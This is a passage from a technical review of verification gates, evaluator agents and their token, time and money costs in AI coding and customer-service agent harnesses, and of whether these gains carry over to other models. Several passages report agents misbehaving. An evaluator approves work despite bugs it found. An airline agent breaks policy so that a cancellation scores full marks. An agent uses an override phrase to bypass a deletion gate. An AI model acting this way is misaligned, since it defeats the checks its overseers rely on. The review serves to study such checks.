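With Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 8.8% to 26.8%, and the cost per task rose from $0.05 to $0.28. The success rate reached 40.6% when Opus could also suggest exact commands and code, but Opus was then doing part of the repair itself. In 23 of the 50 tasks that Gandhi and colleagues examined, the agent had copied more than 30% of the lines in its patch from the critic.

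### An evaluator that uses the product

A reviewer that only reads code can miss a button that does nothing. In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes an evaluator agent that opens a finished web application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. The evaluator also tests the server and checks the database's state.

The evaluator is part of a harness for building whole applications from a short request. A planning agent expands the request into a specification, and a coding agent builds one feature at a time. Before each stage, the coding agent and the evaluator agree on the criteria for finishing it. One stage of building a game-making program had 27 criteria. If the work falls below the required standard on any of the evaluator's measures, the stage fails and the coding agent receives a description of the problems.

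Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent on the same request, using Claude Opus 4.5. TeamDay's *Anthropic's GAN-Inspired Harness for Autonomous App Building* reports that the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took 6 hours and cost $200. The game in the single agent's program didn't respond to the controls, but the one in the harness's program was playable. The comparison covers only one run of each version, and the planner also gave the harness a much longer specification, so the results don't show how much the evaluator contributed.

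In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious features. The developer read its logs, looked for judgments he disagreed with and revised its prompt over several rounds. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in less accessible parts of the program.

Anthropic also sells review against a rubric without this specialised harness, as a feature called outcomes. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. This fits the formula, since harder problems leave more mistakes to repair. But the figure comes from Anthropic's own tests, and the announcement doesn't describe the tasks or how often the grader rejected good work.

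When Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic removed the separate stages and ran the evaluator only after the coding agent had finished a full build. The company found that the evaluator was unnecessary overhead on work the new model could do reliably alone, but still helped on harder work. In one run, which took about four hours and cost $124, the coding agent built a music production program, and the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound.

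## What checking costs in tokens, time and money

Reading even a short file uses more tokens than the file contains, because the harness sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. An extra read means sending everything already in the prompt one more time, then sending the file's text again at every later step.

### The cost of one extra read

Suppose a run has $T$ steps, starts with a prompt of $c_0$ tokens and grows by $g$ tokens per step. Its total input is

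$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl(c_0+(i-1)g\bigr)=Tc_0+\frac{T(T-1)}{2}\,g$$

Now suppose the agent reads one more file, of $s$ tokens, after step $t$. The request for the file takes an extra model call with a prompt of $c_0+tg$ tokens. The file then stays in the prompt for the remaining $T-t$ steps, so the extra input is

$$c_0+tg+(T-t)s$$

A 20-step run that starts with 5,000 tokens of context and grows by 1,000 per step uses 290,000 input tokens. Reading a 2,000-token file after step 5 adds 40,000 tokens, or 14%: 10,000 for the extra call and 30,000 for keeping the file in context over the remaining 15 steps. Reading it after step 18 adds 27,000 tokens, or 9%: 23,000 for the call and 4,000 for keeping the file in context. The late read uses fewer tokens, but by then the agent may already have made the edit it needed the file for.

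A gate adds more tokens when it has to reject an edit before the agent reads the file. If the agent tries to edit after step 5 and the harness rejects the edit, the run needs two extra calls, one for the failed edit and one for the read. If the failed edit and the error message add 1,000 tokens to the prompt, the extra tokens rise from 40,000 to 66,000, or 23% of the run. If the agent has already read the file, the gate adds no tokens, because the harness does the check in ordinary code.

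Requesting several files at once also uses fewer tokens. Three 2,000-token files add 100,000 tokens if the agent reads them in one step after step 5, and 126,000 if it reads them in three separate steps. Fan and colleagues' harness allows up to eight read-only tool calls in a single step. A gate should therefore list everything missing in its first rejection, so the agent doesn't discover the requirements one at a time.

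The size of a tool's output matters for the same reason. A 5,000-token test log that enters the prompt halfway through the example run adds 65,000 tokens, while a 500-token list of failures adds 20,000.

### How prompt caching changes the cost

Providers discount the repeated text. As *Silent and Costly* (2026) explains, a provider can reuse its earlier processing when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as a previous one. Agents benefit because each prompt is normally the last one plus a little new material.

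Anthropic's *Pricing* listed three input prices for Claude Opus 5.5 in December 2026. A million tokens cost $4 without caching, $5 when the provider stores them for five minutes, and $0.20 when it reads them back. With a storage price of $w$ per token and a reading price of $r$, the extra file costs

$$ws+r\bigl(c_0+tg+(T-t-1)s\bigr)$$

For the same 20-step run, the input costs are:

| Opus 5.5 | Whole run | Read added after step 5 | Read added after step 18 |
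|---|---|---|---|
| Without caching | $1.16 | $0.160 (14%) | $0.108 (9%) |
| With caching | $0.173 | $0.018 (10%) | $0.015 (9%) |

Caching cuts the price of the early read by almost 90% but hardly changes its share of the bill, because the rest of the run gets cheaper too. These figures exclude output tokens, which cost $20 per million. Generating 500 tokens of reasoning before the file is read adds another cent, more than half the cost of the extra input.

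Savings in practice are usually smaller than in this example. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured total cost reductions of 41% to 80% over more than 500 research sessions with models from three providers. Prices also change quickly. Anthropic charged $0.20 per million cached tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in October 2026 and $0.10 in December.

A badly placed check can lose the caching discount. If the harness keeps a changing list of missing evidence at the top of the prompt, each change makes the provider process everything below it again. Fan and colleagues' harness avoids this by adding the current plan after the conversation. Shortening a conversation by replacing an old tool result with a brief note also loses the discount on everything after the note.

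Slow checks can outlast the cache. Suppose the agent runs a 20-minute test suite after step 15 of the example, when the prompt is 20,000 tokens long. The five-minute storage expires before the tests finish, and storing the prompt again costs $0.10, compared with about $0.01 if it were still cached. Anthropic also sells one-hour storage for $8 per million tokens. Using it throughout would add $0.07 to the run, so it would pay for itself the first time a test suite takes this long late in the run.

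A separate reviewer benefits less from caching, because a different model has to process the agent's trajectory from the beginning. That trajectory is 25,000 tokens long by the end of the example run. Reading it once at the ordinary Opus price costs $0.10, or 58% of what the agent spent on input during the whole run. A reviewer given only the request and a 3,000-token patch costs about a cent, but it has no record of what the agent inspected.

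### Where coding agents spend their tokens

In the largest study of agent spending discussed here, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models in the OpenHands harness on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, four times per task. Input accounted for most of the cost, even with caching.

If each step adds the same amount of input, the total rises roughly with the square of the number of steps, not exponentially as they describe it. Doubling the example run to 40 steps raises the total from 290,000 tokens to 980,000.

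For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues also divided each run into phases:

| Phase | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| Planning, setup and first reproduction of the bug | 10.0% |
| Searching and reading code | 30.4% |
| Editing and debugging | 33.5% |
| Testing and verification | 16.6% |
| Final checks, cleanup and summary | 9.5% |

This agent spent nearly half its steps looking at code or testing it before anybody added a gate. In every phase, rereading cached text was the largest part of the bill. That may no longer be true for newer models with steeper discounts. In the 20-step Opus example, storing new text costs $0.12 and rereading old text costs $0.05.

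Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs contained far more repeated views and edits of the same files. An agent that has gone wrong will naturally return to the same files, so this doesn't show that rereading is useless. But it is a reason to check whether a gate produces new evidence or only repeats what the agent has already seen.

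A budget for checks is hard to set in advance. The agents' forecasts of their own token use correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use (0.39 or less) and were usually too low. Human estimates of difficulty were not much better as a guide. Of the tasks experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour. A harness can more safely limit checks by counting the tokens the run has already used.

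*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an analysis by Salim and colleagues of ChatDev, a system in which several agents divide up the work of a software team. In that analysis, the code-review phase used 59.4% of all tokens with GPT-5.

### When a check pays for itself

Let $C$ be the average cost of an attempt and $p$ the success rate. Each solved task then costs $C/p$, including the money spent on failures. A check that raises the cost by a fraction $k$ and the success rate by $\Delta$ lowers the cost per solved task only if

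$$\frac{C(1+k)}{p+\Delta}<\frac{C}{p}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k<\frac{\Delta}{p}$$

A check that takes an agent from 50% to 55% may therefore add up to 10% to the cost of an attempt.

With GPT-5-mini in mini-swe-agent, ECLoop's gate raised the success rate from 56.2% to 68.0%, a relative gain of 21%, and cut the cost per attempt by 10.2%. The cost per solved task fell from 8.4 cents to 6.2 cents. Even if the gate had made each attempt a fifth more expensive, a solved task would have cost no more than it did without the gate.

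The stored plan fails the test with the smallest Nemotron-3 model. Fan and colleagues found that it raised success by 85%, from 13.6% to 25.2%, but raised the cost per task by 350%, from $0.02 to $0.09. The cost per solved task rose from about 15 cents to about 36 cents. The prices are rounded to the nearest cent, so the actual increase in cost per task could be as low as 240%.

That doesn't make the plan a bad purchase. The rule treats a failed attempt as costing nothing beyond its tokens, whereas somebody usually has to notice the failure and deal with it. If each failure costs a further amount $h$, the condition becomes

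$$k<\frac{\Delta}{p}\left(1+\frac{h}{C}\right)$$

For the small Nemotron model, the plan saves money once a failure costs more than about six cents to handle, which is less than the cost of a minute of a developer's time. The simple rule is a good guide when a program can detect failures and retry automatically, but a poor one when a wrong patch reaches a person or a wrong cancellation reaches a customer.

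### Waiting for a check

Token counts are a poor guide to how long a check takes. Reading a file is almost instant, but the agent needs another model call to request it. A test suite may add few tokens but take 20 minutes to run. *SPORK* (2026) describes the usual agent loop as one in which the agent does nothing while a tool runs.

Studies disagree about whether agents spend more time waiting for the model or for tools. In the real coding sessions covered by *TraceLab* (2026), tools took 59.8% of the 2,783 hours of response time. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model took 71% to 98% of the running time on every benchmark. The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. *JS²* (2026) reports that the model took 99.87% of the time on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises whose tests finish almost immediately. A real project may have to compile for minutes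 before its tests can start.

For search agents, the extra model calls matter more. *JS²* puts the model's share of the time at 72% on HotpotQA and 60% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Roh and Han tested READ-GATE on both question sets but don't report times. The gate increased the number of steps by 71% on MuSiQue, another of their question sets, so users would probably notice the delay there.

Tests are the obvious place for coding agents to save time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that running tests took 73.3% of the time spent on shell commands with Claude Haiku and 44.5% with GLM. Running a 20-minute suite after each of five edits adds 100 minutes. Running only the affected tests after each edit and the full suite once at the end could catch most of the same mistakes in much less time. In the same study, preparing the container (the agent's isolated environment) and starting the agent took 31% to 48%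 of the total time. A reviewer that needs its own clean copy of the project may have to wait for that setup again.

Running several reviewers in parallel takes only as long as the slowest one. Three reviews of 30, 45 and 90 seconds take 90 seconds in parallel and 165 in turn, but use the same number of tokens either way. Delays can be very uneven. In *SPORK*'s measurements on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, the median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. If three such calls run in parallel and their delays are independent, the chance that at least one is that slow is about 14%.

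A harness can also let the agent continue while a reviewer works. This avoids a delay when the reviewer approves, but if the reviewer objects, the agent may have to discard everything it did in the meantime. It therefore suits edits on a private copy of a project better than refunds or deletions.

Under a time limit, a slow check can reduce the number of tasks an agent solves, as extra reasoning did for LangChain's agent. Researchers who compare a harness with and without a check should report how many runs hit the limit, since a drop in solved tasks may come from the time limit rather than the check's advice.

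Checks that need a person are usually the slowest. In *TraceLab*, waiting for the user made up 92.3% of session time, or 64.3% when each pause was capped at an hour. An approval gate adds to this waiting, while a test suite that runs when the user is away may not delay anyone.

### Saving money by ending bad attempts early

Later steps cost more because the prompt is longer by then. In the 20-step example, the first ten steps use 95,000 input tokens and the last ten use 195,000. Stopping a hopeless run halfway therefore saves two-thirds of its input tokens, and about half its cost with caching at the Opus 5.5 prices.

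Agents don't reliably stop on their own. Bai and colleagues found that eight models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi-K2. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a study of 2,000 runs on short programming problems, found that some agents struggled repeatedly with the same compile error, while others kept revising solutions that already passed every test.

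A harness can detect some of this without another model, for example by counting identical errors, but it may also stop runs that would have recovered. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks, and a check stops half of the failing runs and 5% of the successful ones at the midpoint. If stopping a run saves half its cost, spending falls by 11.5%. The success rate falls from 60% to 57%, a relative loss of 5%, so each solved task becomes about 7% cheaper. If the check stopped more than about 14% of the successful runs, each solved task would become more expensive.

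Xu and colleagues attribute ECLoop's lower cost to redirecting the agent, which can save money without abandoning the task. Counting the steps the gate removed from failed runs would test that explanation more directly, but they don't report this number.

### Costs in four studies

The table below applies the break-even rule to READ-GATE, ECLoop, Chen and colleagues' prompts about writing tests, and Fan and colleagues' stored plans on SWE-bench Verified. None of the four studies reports how long tasks took, so the number of steps or model calls is only a rough substitute. Fan and colleagues list only one input price per model, so their dollar figures appear to leave out caching discounts.

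READ-GATE's dollar figures need particular caution. Roh and Han report that the cost of a HotpotQA question fell from $0.0052 to $0.0020 with the gate, even though the agent took more steps and retrieved more text. The version that inserted a passage cost about the same, $0.0019. This suggests that the plain runs were billed or cached differently from the later ones, not that the gate saved money. If the same difference affected MuSiQue, the gate raised the cost there by more than the reported 54%.

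Every change in the table that raised the cost per attempt also raised the cost per solved task. All the changes that lowered the cost per solved task did so by making attempts cheaper, and in some cases the agent solved slightly fewer tasks.

| Case | Cost per task | Total tokens per task | Steps or model calls | Relative change in success | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ-GATE, HotpotQA | −62%, doubtful | Not reported | +18% | +4% | Lower, doubtful |
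| READ-GATE, 2WikiMultiHopQA | −34%, doubtful | Not reported | +22% | +8% | Lower, doubtful |
| READ-GATE, MuSiQue | +54%, doubtful | Not reported | +71% | +27% | Higher |
| ECLoop, four combinations of model and harness | −1.5% to −10.2% | −1.4% to −12.1% | Not reported | +6% to +26% | Lower |
| GPT-5.2, told to write tests | Not reported | Input +9.0%, output +19.8% | +5.5% | 0% | Higher, judging by tokens |
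| Gemini 3 Pro, told to write tests | Not reported | Input −3.7%, output −1.5% | −2.8% | −1% | About the same |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, told not to write tests | Not reported | Input −49.0%, output −43.1% | −35.4% | −4% | Lower, judging by tokens |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, told not to write tests | Not reported | Input −32.9%, output −14.0% | Fewer | −3% | Lower, judging by tokens |
| Stored plan, Nemotron-3 30B | About +350% | Not reported | +293% | +85% | Higher |
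| Stored plan, Nemotron-3 120B | +36% | Not reported | +20% | −6% | Higher |
| Stored plan, Nemotron-3 550B | −30% | Not reported | −24% | −3% | Lower |
| Stored plan, Mistral-Medium-3.5 | −32% | Not reported | −23% | −1% | Lower |

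## Whether the gains carry over to other models

A check that was worth running with one model may not be worth running with the next. One explanation for these gains is that the check makes an agent inspect before it edits or answers, when it otherwise wouldn't. On this explanation, the benefit disappears once models learn to inspect unprompted.

The other account is that a gate provides a guarantee that no model's behavior can. Reddy and colleagues argue this for their airline gates. They accept that a stronger model may attempt fewer forbidden changes, but call a gate "a different kind of guarantee" because it blocks the known violation whenever it fires.

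### What each account predicts

A gate's total gain is roughly how often it fires times the gain each time. Under both accounts, a gate could fire less often as models improve, but the accounts differ on the gain per firing.

If a check repairs a habit, the gain per firing should also be smaller with a stronger model. A model that usually inspects when it needs to will mostly skip inspection when it already knows the answer, so more of the remaining rejections will be false blocks. The gain per firing should not shrink for a gate that guarantees a forbidden action is blocked, because a forbidden cancellation is just as wrong when a strong model attempts it. The gain could rise, since a stronger model is better at finding an alternative after a rejection.

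The guarantee account also implies that benchmarks understate the value of protection against rare mistakes. If an agent attempts a forbidden cancellation once in 1,000 conversations, an airline with 100,000 conversations a month would make about 100 forbidden cancellations without a gate. A test of 250 runs would have about a 78% chance of showing none.

The guarantee account should fit rules that check the fact an action depends on, such as whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. Rules that only require the agent to read something first guarantee just that it opened something, so the habit account should fit them better.

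### Weaker and stronger models

Four checks have results for both a weaker and a stronger model. The figures are changes in the success rate, in percentage points:

| Check | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Airline gates, on tasks where one fired | gpt-4o-mini, +19.2 | gpt-5.2, +33.3 |
| ECLoop in mini-swe-agent | GPT-5-mini, +11.8 | MiniMax-M2.5, +4.8 |
| Stored plan, SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 30B, +11.6 | Nemotron-3 550B, −2.0 |
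| Self-Refine, where the model reviews its own patch | GPT-5-mini, −1.4 | MiniMax-M2.5, −1.8 |

The airline gates' results are what we would expect if the guarantee account is right. The gates fired about half as often with gpt-5.2 as with gpt-4o-mini, but the gain where they fired was larger. The gpt-5.2 experiment has not been replicated, and Reddy and colleagues do not claim that this split is statistically significant.

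Newer models can still break the airline's rules. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a booking to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, which the policy doesn't permit, and then cancelled it without checking whether the customer had already flown. Despite these violations, the run got full marks because the benchmark's expected outcome was a cancellation. Without a gate, the agent committed 29 violations over the 50 airline tasks, but that count includes skipped checks, so it is not the number of wrong cancellations.

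The stored plan fits the habit account. It mainly stopped the smallest model from giving up early, which the largest one rarely did.

ECLoop is harder to classify because Xu and colleagues don't report how often the gate postponed an action. Without that figure, we can't separate how often the gate fired from how much each firing helped. Self-Refine produced no gain to begin with, so there was none to carry over.

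Telling an agent to reproduce a bug first and stop if it was gone cut unnecessary edits by 28.0 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 15.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fixed more bugs on the ordinary tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that agents edit working code because most of their training tasks require a change. If so, the habit may persist in more capable models unless developers also train them on tasks where no change is needed.

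The other results don't show whether gains shrink as models get stronger. Chen and colleagues tested the instruction to write tests on only two models, both strong, and Li and Zhao tested their gate on only one agent. Neither study found a gain. Anthropic's decision to relax the read-before-write rule for newer models fits the habit account, but without measurements it is not evidence for it.

### Low and high reasoning effort

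READ-GATE is the clearest evidence for the habit account. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 5.3 points at minimal reasoning effort but lowered it by 7.0 points at medium effort.

But newer models don't always inspect more reliably. Roh and Han also tested gpt-4o-mini, an older model, without the gate. It gave wrong answers after inadequate reading on 12.8% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, compared with 22.1% for GPT-5-mini at minimal effort and 5.7% at medium effort. A developer who switched from gpt-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini at minimal effort would have needed a gate more.

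More reasoning can also fail to help, or make things worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash skipped reading more often with thinking on, and raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort had no significant effect on its unnecessary edits to code that was already fixed.

### A harness evolved on GPT-5.4

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, built a harness automatically with one model and then moved it unchanged to others. They began with a simple harness whose only tool was a shell, and repeated this cycle ten times:

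1. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort attempts the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 twice each.
2. A second agent reads the trajectories and writes a report on why runs failed.
3. A third agent edits the harness and predicts which tasks each edit will fix or endanger.
4. The next round tests those predictions, and the system reverts edits that didn't work.

The best version solved 77.0% of the tasks, compared with 69.7% for the original. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because Lin and colleagues used the same tasks to develop the harness and to choose the best of ten rounds.

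Several of the new components concern verification. One is a gate in the shell tool. Once a final check passes, the gate records the files that the check used and blocks commands that would delete them. In one task, the agent had rendered a correct image, verified it and then deleted it while tidying up, although its prompt advised against destroying verified work. Both runs of this task failed before the gate was added, and both passed with it.

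At first, the agent could override this gate by adding a special phrase to its command. In a task to set up a web server, it used the phrase to delete the page it had just published. The eighth round's harness removed the override for such deletions, and both runs of that task then passed.

The harness also gained middleware, code that runs between the model and its tools. One part makes the agent run a final check similar to the benchmark's own. Another sends the agent a reminder if it detects a weak check during the run, such as confirming that a file exists without testing its contents. The reminders originally followed the tool's output, where the agent often ignored them, so a later version put them in the next prompt as a separate message.

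To see which components mattered, Lin and colleagues added each one to the original harness alone:

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| With long-term memory, 12 lessons from earlier runs | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| With new tools, including the gate on deletions | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| With middleware, including the final check | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| With the new system prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% |
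| All components | 77.0% | 53.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that memory, tools and middleware produce the improvement and that prompt text doesn't. The evidence is thin, because adding one component changed the total by only two to five tasks. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the full harness gained. Their explanation is that memory, middleware and the prompt all push the agent towards the same final verification, so combining them wastes steps on repeated checks.

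The gains for each model on the same 89 tasks were as follows:

| Model | Original harness | Evolved harness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort, used to build the harness | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | – | – | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | – | – | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 |

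If the harness made no difference, all five transfers would come out positive only about 3% of the time, so some of the benefit probably carried over. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models depend more on the harness. That fits DeepSeek's result but not Gemini's, since Gemini was the weakest model but gained the least of the three models made by other companies.

GPT-5.4 itself kept less than a third of the gain at other reasoning-effort settings. The evolved harness's step and time limits suited high effort, and more runs timed out at extra-high effort.

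The component test used only GPT-5.4 at high effort, so it can't show whether the verification components caused the other models' gains. The lessons in memory came from these same 89 tasks and could have helped any model that attempted them. On SWE-bench Verified, the evolved harness raised GPT-5.4's success rate only from 75.2% to 75.6%, though it used 12% fewer tokens.

### Other transfers between models

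Harnesses built in similar ways have helped some new models and harmed others. *HarnessCompass* (2026) moved a harness from GPT-5.4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and raised Sonnet's success rate from 70.2% to 73.6% on tasks not used to build the harness. *MemoHarness* (2026) built a harness with GPT-5.3-Codex and reports gains of 3.8 to 23.3 points on Terminal-Bench for six models. GPT-4.1, a much older model, gained the least, so weaker models don't always gain more.

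The method used to build the harness also matters. *AutoSaddler* (2026) compares three harnesses that were optimized with Claude Opus 4.6 and then run with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 on GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants. AutoSaddler's own harness scored 35.6%, compared with 30.0% for the default harness. The other two optimized harnesses scored 31.4% and 30.2%.

In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate on software security tasks by 24.5 points and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2. A harness built for Gemma raised Gemma's success rate by 32.2 points. Rebuilding the harness for each model took a few hundred training runs, which may be worth doing when reusing another model's harness could lower the success rate.

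A harness developed with one model doesn't necessarily work better with a closely related model than with an unrelated one. *HarnessNet* (2026) evolved a harness for simulated household tasks using Qwen3.5-9B. With that harness, Ornith1.5-9B, which is derived from Qwen3.5-9B, completed 49.5% of the tasks, while a small Gemma model from a different family completed 68.8%. Both models failed most of the tasks without a harness.

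These experiments changed many parts of a harness at once, so none of them isolates the effect of a rule that makes the agent inspect before it acts.

### Shortening old context

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested one fixed package of rules on four models. The package mainly frees space in the prompt. When the prompt reaches half its maximum length, the harness keeps the four newest tool results in full and shortens older ones to their beginning and end. It also interrupts the agent when it repeats failing commands or keeps reading without making an edit, and prevents a few predictable command errors.

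Lewis fixed the settings while working with Qwen3.6 and then applied them to the other models without retuning. Each model attempted the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 20,480 tokens of context and eight minutes per attempt:

| Model | Tasks solved without the package | Tasks solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 43 | 72 |
| Devstral | 22 | 53 |
| Nemotron | 16 | 25 |
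| Qwen3.8 | 32 | 54 |

Nemotron's increase could be due to chance, but the other three increases are very unlikely to be. The package transferred well because all four models were short of prompt space. Without the package, a run ended when the prompt was full, even if the agent had not finished. With Qwen3.6, the package roughly doubled the number of model calls because runs could continue.

When Lewis raised the limit to 262,144 tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 102 tasks without the package and 101 with it. Fan and colleagues also found that the gain was smaller with a higher limit in their own harness. Across four models, managing the context added an average of 35.7 points on SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 2.7 points with 128,000.

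Lewis's result is good evidence that a harness change can carry over to other models, but it doesn't show that forced inspection does. The package never requires the agent to read anything. Its rule against repeated reading could conflict with a gate that requires the agent to reopen a file.

### Why transfer is hard to judge

Training can make a model dependent on a particular harness. *CoTrace* (2026) trained a model on examples of successful work while also developing a harness for it. In mini-swe-agent, the model solved 24.7% of SWE-bench Lite, and 155 of its runs ended without a patch. In its own harness, the model solved 35.0%, and 64 runs ended without a patch. Testing it only in mini-swe-agent could easily have made it seem weak.

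A new gate can cause a similar mismatch if it uses unfamiliar tools or error messages. For example, when Fan and colleagues left the smallest Nemotron-3 model with only a shell, it kept calling tools it knew from training. They also cite a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 did best in OpenHands and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in SWE-agent, so even models from the same company can suit different harnesses.

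Developers usually tune rules by studying one model's mistakes, which gives that model an advantage in any comparison with other models. LangChain's run with Claude Opus 4.6 has this problem. Testing on new tasks only partly solves it. *TransHarness* (2026) freezes each harness, then tests it on separate benchmarks and with other models.

A gain is hard to measure on a benchmark that is nearly solved. Suppose a check corrects 20% of an agent's failures and breaks nothing. It adds 8 points if the agent starts at 60%, but only 1 point if it starts at 95%. On 500 tasks, 1 point is five extra successes, and a McNemar test requires at least six for significance.

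### The newest models tested

None of the experiments above tests a check on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The most capable models in the main experiments on each check were these:

| Check | Most capable models tested |
|---|---|
| Read-before-write rule for files, on its own | None |
| READ-GATE | GPT-5-mini at medium effort |
| Airline gates | GPT-5.2 |
| ECLoop | MiniMax-M2.5 |
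| Prompt to reproduce a bug and stop if it is gone | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex |
| Instruction to write tests | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Stored plan | Nemotron-3 550B, Mistral-Medium-3.5 |
| Completion messages | Qwen3.8-Max |
| Enforced reproduction tests in EviACT | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Separate reviewer of finished patches | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The results with Claude Opus 5.5 only partly show whether the gains carry over, because EviACT's score with it is close to the ceiling of SWE-bench Lite, and Shen and colleagues measured only how well the model judged patches.
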